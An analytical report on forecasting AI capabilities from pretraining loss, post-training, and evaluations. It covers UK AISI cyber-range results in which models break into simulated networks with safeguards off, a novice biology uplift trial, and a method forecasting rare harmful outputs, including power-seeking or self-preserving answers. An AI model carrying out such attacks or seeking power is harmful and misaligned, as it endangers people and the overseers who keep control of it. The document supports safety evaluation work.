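Nobody can tell from these records which company has the better pretrained models. Each company used its own code, and one codebase may be easier to predict. The tokenizer also affects the loss. Suppose a model's values of −ln p add up to 90 over a piece of code. If the tokenizer splits the code into 100 tokens, the loss per token is 0.90. If it splits the code into 90 tokens, the loss is 1.00, although the model predicts the code equally well.

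The Japanese news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that only the slopes of the two curves can be compared. Even the slopes need some care, because the second tokenizer in the example would also make every yearly fall in loss 11% larger. Comparing each company's current pace with its own earlier pace is safer.

The same problem may affect comparisons within OpenAI's record. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has about twice as many tokens and usually splits text into fewer pieces. Without a correction, GPT-4o's loss would look too high, and the chart would leave out some of the progress made after GPT-4.

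### Equal loss, unequal ability

Anthropic compared losses with scores on AECI, its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives the figures as oaoage reports them. The OpenAI losses use the same scale as OpenAI's own record.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
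| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | about the same for all three Claude models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about the same for all three Claude models | 140 |

In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also reports these scores for GPT-4o and o3 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The losses of GPT-4o and o1 are so close that OpenAI may well have built both on the same pretrained model, or on two very similar ones. If so, the comparison is close to a controlled experiment on post-training.

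In the kind of reinforcement learning used for reasoning models, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. This training doesn't change the published loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) says that pretraining supplies the knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the software around the model lets the model apply it.

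On Epoch AI's public index, o1 scores 142.7 and o3 scores 147.1, which agrees fairly well with Anthropic's figures. If the two scales match, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 corresponds to a rise from about 2% to about 68% of ARC-AGI puzzles solved. A forecaster who knew both models' losses to three decimal places would have expected the models to do equally well.

The same effect is smaller in the Claude models, which gained ten points at roughly constant loss. Seven of those points came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first Claude model that could reason at length before answering. The other three came earlier, so post-training can also raise ability without that kind of reasoning.

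Loss still helps predict capabilities when post-training is similar. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o both answered without long reasoning, and GPT-4.5, which had the lower loss, scored ten points higher. But Anthropic chose these examples to argue that loss alone is not enough. They show that models with equal loss can score very differently, but they are weaker evidence of how large the difference usually is.

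### GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is the clearest case of a developer lowering the loss but getting a model that many users found disappointing. The notes in *GPT 4.5* quote members of the model's team as saying that each whole GPT number conventionally meant a hundredfold increase, which would make half a step about tenfold.

The team also said that developers can predict the loss on held-out text, and that a lower loss brings greater intelligence "in all these intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". The loss forecast can be checked, but the team didn't specify which abilities will improve or by how much. Weights & Biases adds that small improvements in loss can cause disproportionately large changes in a model's behavior, which makes an accurate loss forecast even less useful for predicting particular abilities.

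GPT-4.5 improved unevenly, according to OpenAI's launch figures. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and o3-mini was a smaller reasoning model that OpenAI had released a month earlier.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

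GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all three benchmarks, by 7 to 27 points, but a much smaller model trained with more reinforcement learning beat both. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned at launch that GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model and would not crush benchmarks.

Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, wrote that everything about GPT-4.5 was a little better, but in ways that were hard to point to. He then posted five pairs of answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 without saying which was which, and voters preferred GPT-4's answer in four of them. The poll was informal and used mostly creative prompts, so it is weak evidence about the model's knowledge, but it suggests that users may not notice even a substantial improvement in loss. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service in July 2025, after launching a cheaper model there.

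OpenAI's loss fell much further in 2026, so the later record doesn't support the claim that pretraining had stopped producing worthwhile gains, which some people concluded from the reception. It does support the narrower claim that, in early 2025, a developer could gain more ability from reinforcement learning than from a roughly tenfold increase in pretraining.

### How fast ability rises at a fixed loss

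A few striking pairs of models can't show how much ability a forecaster misses on average by looking only at loss. The best available estimate comes from open models, whose pretrained versions anyone can test. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, collected 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and fitted

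ECI = a + b·(loss of the pretrained model) + c·(release date)

Among models with equal loss, ability rose by an estimated 6.9 points a year (the constant c, with a 95% range of 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so ability at fixed loss rose about 52% as fast, with a range of 35% to 75%.

Over two years, 6.9 points a year adds up to about 14 points, most of the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A developer who forecast the loss perfectly but assumed that post-training would stay the same would have badly underestimated the model.

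Ivanov corrected for differences between tokenizers and used only text newer than all the models' training data. The result hardly changed when the loss came from web text, code or a miscellaneous collection. Larger changes to the analysis, such as using models from only one company, moved the estimate more, but 52% stayed within the error range each time.

The estimate has other limits. It uses release date as a proxy for everything that improved over time, including longer reasoning and better fine-tuning data, so the 6.9 points are not purely an effect of reinforcement learning. The 52% also comes from dividing an average trend across all 19 models by the trend of the best ones. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, whose developers may use a different share of their compute for post-training.

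The gains from post-training also vary with the test. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, although progress on other measures sped up when reasoning models arrived. WeirdML V2 gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted settings. A forecaster who adds 6.9 points a year to every benchmark would probably overestimate progress on tests like this one.

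### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026

Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's losses by release date, leaving out the company's unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast.

The 0.022 is an average of two very different periods. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 below GPT-3.5's, and then the loss stayed flat for a long time. The record therefore looks more like a fall, a stall and another fall than a slow decline that suddenly steepened. The earlier fall ended, which matters to anyone extending the steep line.

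If compute grows at a steady rate, a scaling law predicts that loss will fall by less each year. Something else must have changed in 2026, and people disagree about what.

#### More compute

Extra compute probably contributed to the fall in OpenAI's loss from 0.876 to 0.76, but it can't account for most of it. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and its loss was only 0.034 lower. At that rate, going from 0.876 to 0.76 would take roughly 2,600 times as much compute, even without diminishing returns.

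机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used far less. Some of these models advanced the frontier. 10^26 FLOP is less than three times the compute of Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in 2024.

#### Delayed improvements arriving together

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that publicly known events explain most of the jump. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and in that time it accumulated research results and computing capacity that it could not fully use. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once the company had fixed its pretraining problems, it could apply the whole backlog and then train larger models in quick succession.

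This fits the long flat stretch well, but gw presents it as the leading explanation, not as an established fact. If it is right, forecasters can expect the loss to fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

#### AI-assisted research

AI systems may have sped up the research that lowers the loss. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, though it concerns ability rather than loss. Mowshowitz reports that METR attributed most of the recent acceleration in ability there to AI doing research.

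A post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous writer, offers a simpler explanation. The rate of improvement in released models about doubled only once at each company, in 2024 at OpenAI and in late 2025 at Anthropic. Nobody credits AI agents with OpenAI's speedup, because agents were too weak in 2024. Anthropic may have started large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI and got the same boost from it.

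Reinforcement learning can't explain a fall in pretraining loss, because it comes after pretraining. The drop in loss for Anthropic's November model must have another cause, such as better data, a better design or more compute, and AI may have helped with any of these. An OpenAI model released in February or March 2026 is based largely on research from 2025 or earlier, when agents could do much less, so AI assistance is a more plausible cause of OpenAI's later improvements than of the first.

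#### A measurement artefact

According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out set is small. Ord also objected that the test uses only code, while recent models train on more code than older ones did. The recent models could have become much better at predicting code without improving as much elsewhere.

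Ivanov's results weaken this objection, because losses on code, web text and other material rose and fell together across the 19 open models. But those models come from other developers. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing its losses on ordinary text.

The horizontal axis may also be misleading, because Cotra and Denain had to use release dates, while the loss depends on when OpenAI finished pretraining. If OpenAI released its 2026 models sooner after training them than it used to, the points would lie closer together and the line would look steeper. Raschka would like to see the loss plotted against training compute instead, which would show whether the newer models follow the old scaling law or a better one.

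Delayed improvements seem to best explain why the fall began, but the evidence does not yet show what is sustaining it. The next few models should help settle this, because the fall should slow if it comes from a backlog of improvements, but not necessarily if it comes from effective AI-assisted research.

### What to expect at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, a level OpenAI may reach soon. Getting there from 0.76 would take five to six months at the 2026 rate, or about three years at the earlier rate. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki also thinks fundamental advances in pretraining could arrive in quick succession as soon as 2027, as results in mathematics did.

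The difficulty of the remaining step depends on the floor, which nobody knows. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 closes 19% of the gap to the floor if the floor is 0.4, and 64% if it is 0.65. Under the invented law used earlier, where a tenfold increase in compute closes a fifth of the gap, closing 19% takes about 9 times the compute and closing 64% takes about 34,000 times. A better training recipe could reduce the compute needed in either case.

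The claim about capabilities is harder to assess. KIberblick reports that Pachocki does not know which abilities will appear and thinks that perhaps nobody is testing for them yet. OpenAI matched abilities to losses after it had seen both, so Yudkowsky's objection that nobody predicted such matches applies to the whole list of milestones.

The past record also gives little reason to think that models with the same loss will have the same abilities. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses, as Mowshowitz observes, but GPT-5.5 came much later and had far stronger post-training. The model that produced the mathematical results at 0.76 had also gone through OpenAI's latest reinforcement learning. The same pretrained model would probably not have produced them with 2023 post-training. A model's abilities at 0.69 will depend on the post-training OpenAI has by then, which a loss forecast does not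 include.

### Forecasting reinforcement learning

A full forecast would therefore need a scaling law for post-training too. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) looked for one in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour). They fitted an S-curve to the share of problems a model solves as its reinforcement learning proceeds:

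R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C is the compute spent so far, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

Their largest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, and the second half of the run followed it closely. They repeated the test on a larger mixture-of-experts model, using the first 16,000 hours to predict performance up to 45,000 hours. The extrapolation factors were 2 and 2.8, much smaller than the factor of 333 for Marin's Delphi.

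The ceiling causes the same trouble here as the floor does for loss. In this invented example, two curves start from a pass rate of 20% and agree at 2,500 and 10,000 GPU-hours, but they have different ceilings:

| GPU-hours | Pass rate with a ceiling of 60% | Pass rate with a ceiling of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 28% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 50,000 | 53% | 57% |
| 100,000 | 56% | 62% |

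A developer with results only up to 10,000 hours could not choose between them. Khatri and colleagues reduced the problem by fitting much more of the run. When they repeated a run three times, the estimated ceilings varied by about two points.

They also found that some design choices raise the level of performance a model can eventually reach, while others mainly change how quickly it approaches that level. A method that performs better in a short run can therefore perform worse in a long one. Developers who compare methods only at small scale may pick the wrong one, just as poorly tuned small runs can mislead them in pretraining.

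These results show that a well-designed reinforcement learning run can be predictable once it is under way, but not that it can be predicted before pretraining. Predicting the curve requires its starting pass rate and ceiling, and both depend on a pretrained model that does not exist yet. The larger model matched the smaller one's performance with about a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, so constants fitted to one model do not apply to another.

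The pass rates also come from held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems, mostly mathematics. A developer who wants to know how training on mathematics will affect a model's ability to find security flaws needs a second forecast, much like the one needed to get from loss to a benchmark score.

A developer could apply the same reinforcement learning to every model in a ladder and extrapolate the constants, but this may fail for small models because they may almost never solve the problems that matter, and reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce. The 25-billion-parameter Delphi model already solved a few of its training problems before reinforcement learning began. A much smaller model that started near zero might have stayed there, and its flat curve would not have indicated the larger model's gain.

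## Forecasts of dangerous capabilities compared with what arrived

Safety plans depend on whether a model has a few specific abilities, such as breaking into a secured network or helping an untrained person make a virus. The forecasts that OpenAI, Meta and Marin have published cover none of these. Most forecasts of dangerous abilities rely on expert judgment or on trends over time, and they have been both too low and too high. AI models improved at hacking faster than people expected, but they helped people less than expected in a biology laboratory.

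### Dates from professional forecasters

In March 2024 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. They tested Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (whether a model can acquire money and computing power and run copies of itself) and self-reasoning (whether it can reason about its own setup and change it). They found no strong dangerous capabilities. They also commissioned professional forecasters to estimate when models would first do well on these tests, and the median dates ranged from 2025 to 2029, depending on the ability.

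A median date means that the forecasters saw a 50% chance of a model passing the test before then. If they judged well, models should pass about half the tests before the predicted dates, so one early pass is not evidence of a bad forecast. Nobody can show that a 2029 date was too early until 2029, although an early pass would show sooner that it was too late. Scoring the forecasts strictly would also require running the original tests on new models with the original pass marks.

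Results on similar tests give a rough idea of how cybersecurity forecasts fared. In a capture-the-flag task, a model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that no model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time a year later. It also solved every task in Cybench, a public capture-the-flag benchmark, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. For tests like these, a forecast of 2025 or 2026 would have been about right and one of 2029 much too late.

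In early 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that attackers were unlikely to make the more advanced uses of AI in cyberattacks before 2025. In 2025, it judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely up to 2027, but that AI was highly likely to help skilled attackers find and exploit unknown flaws in that period. In British intelligence assessments, "unlikely" means a probability of roughly 25% to 35%.

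Tests on simulated networks can't prove a forecast about real attackers right or wrong. But the NCSC's view had clearly changed by December 2026, when it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

### The UK institute's simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practicing attacks. It is a harder test than a capture-the-flag task because the attacker has to complete many steps, most of which depend on earlier ones, across several machines. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates a human expert would need 20 hours to finish them.

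Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in April 2026. AISI let the model use up to 100 million tokens per attempt and gave it network access at the start. The simulated company was small and weakly defended, with no staff looking for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The model did not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems.

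AISI then built harder ranges. Zero Energy, the hardest so far, simulates a company that produces sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design. The earlier ranges each contained a weak path for the model to find. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

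| Range | Model | Complete solves |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, as tested in April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

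GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The conditions favored the models. AISI switched off their cyber safeguards, and the simulated company had no security team. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The safeguards limit what ordinary users can do. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

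AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), because both models did original security research of a kind it had not seen before. That is a reasonable view of the models' general ability, but it is less convincing for this particular network, since nobody knows how much the head start helped.

The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra looks much smaller on short tasks. The security company Irregular tested both models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives average success rates of 94% for Sol and 100% for Astra on individual network-attack tasks, 85% and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, and 51% and 52% on evading detection.

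All-or-nothing scoring can produce this pattern, as it does for answers of many tokens. If an attack takes 20 steps with one try at each, raising the success rate per step from 85% to 99% raises the share of completed attacks from 4% to 82%. These figures are only illustrative, since a real attacker can retry a failed step, but they show why a forecaster cannot reliably tell from good scores on short tasks whether a complete attack is close or far away.

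The number of steps completed is a more gradual measure than whether a model finishes. On The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps and never finished, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished three times. A forecaster who tracked the average could have seen that a complete solve was getting closer. Forecasters had no earlier average to track for Zero Energy, because models solved it the first time AISI used it.

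Forecasts about attacks on "hardened" systems also need to name the test that will be used to judge them. GPT-6 Astra broke into Zero Energy, which Constantin calls a hardened network, every time. Irregular concluded that the same model's abilities did not extend to "fully hardened targets". Both can be right, because they used different targets. But a forecast that a model would be able to attack hardened systems by the end of 2026 would be correct by one test and wrong by the other.

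### What the institute and the developers expected

Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the Zero Energy range to hold "for a lot longer" than it did. Geo News reports that the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said nobody had expected it to be solved before 2027.

Both statements appeared after the result, and neither gave a probability. The size of the error is also unclear. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, so an expectation of January 2027 would have been wrong by about seven weeks, and an expectation of December 2027 by more than a year.

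The institute also tracks the length of security tasks that models can complete, using the same kind of time horizon as METR but usually at an 80% success rate. AISI's post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives two successive estimates of how long this horizon takes to double. The firm Lyptus Research made its own estimate with ten professional security experts, which The Decoder reported in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

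| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Lyptus Research, for the period since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either of AISI's trends implied. AISI had estimated a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. Extending that figure to April 2026 gives about 28 minutes at the slower rate and 40 minutes at the faster one. Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's longest tasks on every attempt, and each was estimated to take an expert at least eight hours. The comparison is rough because Sonnet 4.5 was not necessarily on the trend line, but no plausible starting point would explain the difference.

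AISI says that its curve is an imperfect model and "not a future prediction", so it did not publish a forecast that failed. But it tracks the trend to help governments prepare, and anyone who prepared by extending that trend would have been late. AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable. Without the cap, the newer models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon, so the suite can show that the old trend was too slow but can't measure how fast the new one is.

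A forecast for Mythos Preview could have been right about one of its two checkpoints and wrong about the other. The newer checkpoint completely solved The Last Ones twice as many times as the older one, and it finished Cooling Tower for the first time.

The developers' public statements describe models they had already trained. Digital Watch reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for its cyber abilities, which came from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. If so, a developer can't reliably predict a model's dangerous abilities from its training goals.

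If that account is right and hacking ability follows from general ability, forecasters could first predict general ability and then convert it into a cyber score, much as Ruan and colleagues did for agent benchmarks. But they would still have had to foresee the general improvement in this model, whose benchmark scores Anthropic (2026) described as "a striking leap" over those of Opus 4.6.

OpenAI uses the rating "Critical" for a model that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that the model's preliminary evaluation results were strong enough that it could not rule out this level. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High. The warning was useful because it came before release, but OpenAI based it on tests of Astra, not on extrapolation from smaller models.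 A prediction registered before training, like those OpenAI planned in 2023, would show whether Astra surprised its developer as much as it surprised the institute.

### A biology forecast that was too high

A trial in a real laboratory produced a contrasting result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless stand-in virus and had to work out the methods and materials themselves.

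The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In a companion study, subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) predicted the results for both groups of participants. When deciding how many people to recruit, the researchers had assumed higher rates than the forecasters predicted.

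| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

The 12% forecast for the internet group was not bad. It implied about nine successes among 76 people, and the difference between nine and the actual five could easily be due to chance. But a true success rate of 27% in the other group would have produced about 21 successes, and there were four.

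The trial provides less clear evidence on whether the forecasters were wrong about the relative benefit. They expected access to AI models to multiply the success rate by 2.25. The estimated ratio was 0.79, with a 95% range from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes their forecast. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The finer measurements suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored stages. A statistical model fitted afterwards to all five tasks estimated about a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

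Participants in the trial could use OpenAI's o3 and leading models from Anthropic and Google, with no safety filters. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems, o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. A forecaster who treated the benchmark score as a measure of how much a novice would gain from using the models would have expected a large effect.

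Hong and colleagues suggest two main reasons for the gap. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not recognize a wrong answer. Laboratory work also depends on skills that are hard to put into words, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. For the DNA task, the models often gave participants incorrect sequences and reagents. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so heavier use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

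The result applies to novices and to the models of mid-2025. Later models may give fewer wrong answers, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their estimate as a worst case. The result still shows that even a correct forecast of benchmark scores can lead forecasters to overestimate real-world harm several times over. In the cyber tests, the model carried out the attack itself, but in this study a person had to turn its advice into working cells and DNA, a step the benchmarks did not measure.

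### Rare behavior in a finished model

A model can also pass every safety test and still behave dangerously after release, because users send far more queries than testers do. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict this risk from a small sample. They start from the chance that a given query produces the harmful behavior, which they call its elicitation probability. A query that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, so a tester who tries it once will almost certainly see a refusal.

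The method has three steps:

1. Take a sample of perhaps 1,000 queries and estimate each one's elicitation probability, either by sampling many answers or by computing the probability of a particular harmful text directly.
2. Keep the ten highest probabilities and fit a curve to them.
3. Extend the curve to the number of queries expected after release.

The curve can be written as

−ln Q(n) = K·n^(−v)

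Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds, and K and v are fitted constants. OpenAI's law for GPT-4's coding results has the same form, with training compute in place of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues justify their law with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, these values follow one of a few standard patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution.

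For example, suppose that one query in 100 reaches a probability of 0.1% and one in 1,000 reaches 1%. −ln Q then falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the riskiest query in 10,000 should have a probability of about 4.6%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 13%, even though no query in the original sample exceeded 1%.

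Many small risks can also add up. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using existing Claude models. They compared it with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the whole sample instead of only its extremes. The table converts the methods' average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors.

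| Quantity forecast | Typical error, new method | Typical error, simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of queries above a chosen risk level | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 20-fold | 300-fold |

The forecasts can still be useful despite the 50-fold average error, because most of these probabilities were tiny and 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest query came within a factor of ten. A minority of very large misses raised the average. The new method's errors are also relatively safe in direction, since it underestimated the probability for the riskiest query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

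The method did better in a smaller, more realistic test, in which the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The forecast for the riskiest query was typically off by a factor of about 1.5, and forecasts of whether any query would succeed more than half the time were right in 75% of cases. The researchers also forecast how often different developer instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points. It rose to 14 on questions where no instruction in the sample had made the harmful choice the more likely one, which are the cases where a developer would need a forecast.

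All of these tests extrapolated to at most 1,000 times as many queries, while a popular model may receive billions. They also assumed that users' queries resemble the test queries. Attackers change their approach when it fails, which could make the real risk much higher than the forecast.

Most importantly, the method only forecasts what an existing model will do once many people use it, because the first step requires the model to answer queries. To use it before training, a developer would have to measure K and v on smaller models of increasing size and predict how both change with scale. Jones and colleagues did not attempt that. Post-training would complicate the prediction, because teaching a model to refuse changes the probabilities that the curve describes.

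## Forecasts in safety plans, and what happens when they are wrong

Several AI developers have published safety frameworks, documents that name in advance the abilities they would consider too dangerous without strong safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the frameworks also set out how and when a developer will test for these abilities and how the results affect decisions about building or releasing a model. A developer who follows a framework needs forecasts to decide how often to test, how far below the danger level to set a warning threshold, and when to start building safeguards that may take months to finish.

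### Test intervals and safety margins

The first frameworks tied testing to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests after every fourfold increase, OpenAI's 2023 framework after every twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework after every sixfold increase. Anthropic also tested every three months, and Google DeepMind after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, because a model can improve without more pretraining.

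If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, it takes 12·ln(m)/ln(g) months to grow by a factor of m. The table gives the resulting time between tests for three invented growth rates.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Test at every 2× | Test at every 4× | Test at every 6× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 6 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 7.2 months | 9.3 months |
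| 100-fold | 1.8 months | 3.6 months | 4.7 months |

An interval in compute has one clear advantage over a fixed date, which is that tests come sooner when progress speeds up.

The interval between tests also determines how large the safety margin has to be. Suppose a developer tests after every fourfold increase in compute and sets the alarm at what it believes is a sixfold increase below the danger point. A model that just misses the alarm at one test can grow fourfold before the next, which leaves a factor of only 1.5 to allow for error. GPT-3 and LaMDA became able to do simple arithmetic at levels of compute that differed about fivefold. The forecasts that Snell and colleagues made by fine-tuning could miss by 0.1 in loss, or about a tenfold change in compute on the invented curve used earlier. An error of either size would exceed the 1.5 allowance.

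Later frameworks dropped the fixed multiples. OpenAI's April 2025 version ties testing to deployment and covers every frontier model the company plans to release, as well as internal agents that are a substantial advance. In its February 2025 version, Google DeepMind promises regular tests, with extra ones for models that may be exceptionally capable. Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, as its current policy. The company now publishes periodic reports on the models it has at a given date, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) also covers unreleased models.

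Compute had become a weaker guide to ability by then. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that pretraining took 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers have since relied much more on post-training for reasoning, on synthetic data, and on distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. The newer rules can take gains from these methods into account, but a promise to test "regularly" is so vague that outsiders would struggle to show a developer had broken it. Under the old rules, anyone who knew a model's effective compute could tell when a test was due.

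It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a warning level. METR, which had access to extensive private data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If so, Anthropic had entered its safety margin without recognizing it. Anthropic's report lists among the limitations of its risk assessment that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

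### The European code and compute thresholds

Developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI must define tiers of risk and forecast when they will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions. They must also include a safety margin that allows for later improvements to a model and for the past accuracy of similar assessments. That is a sensible requirement, but few developers have published enough forecasts for outsiders to calculate how accurate they have been.

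The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP, as 机器之心 reports. Such a threshold is an implicit forecast that models below it will not be dangerous enough to need the extra rules. Compute thresholds are popular for good reason, since a developer knows how much compute a training run will use before starting it.

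In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) criticized governments for writing rules on the assumption that larger pretraining runs lead to more advanced abilities. Evidence was growing that scaling up pretraining might be "hitting a wall," and companies were turning to models that reason at length before answering. If so, rules tied to pretraining compute would target the wrong stage.

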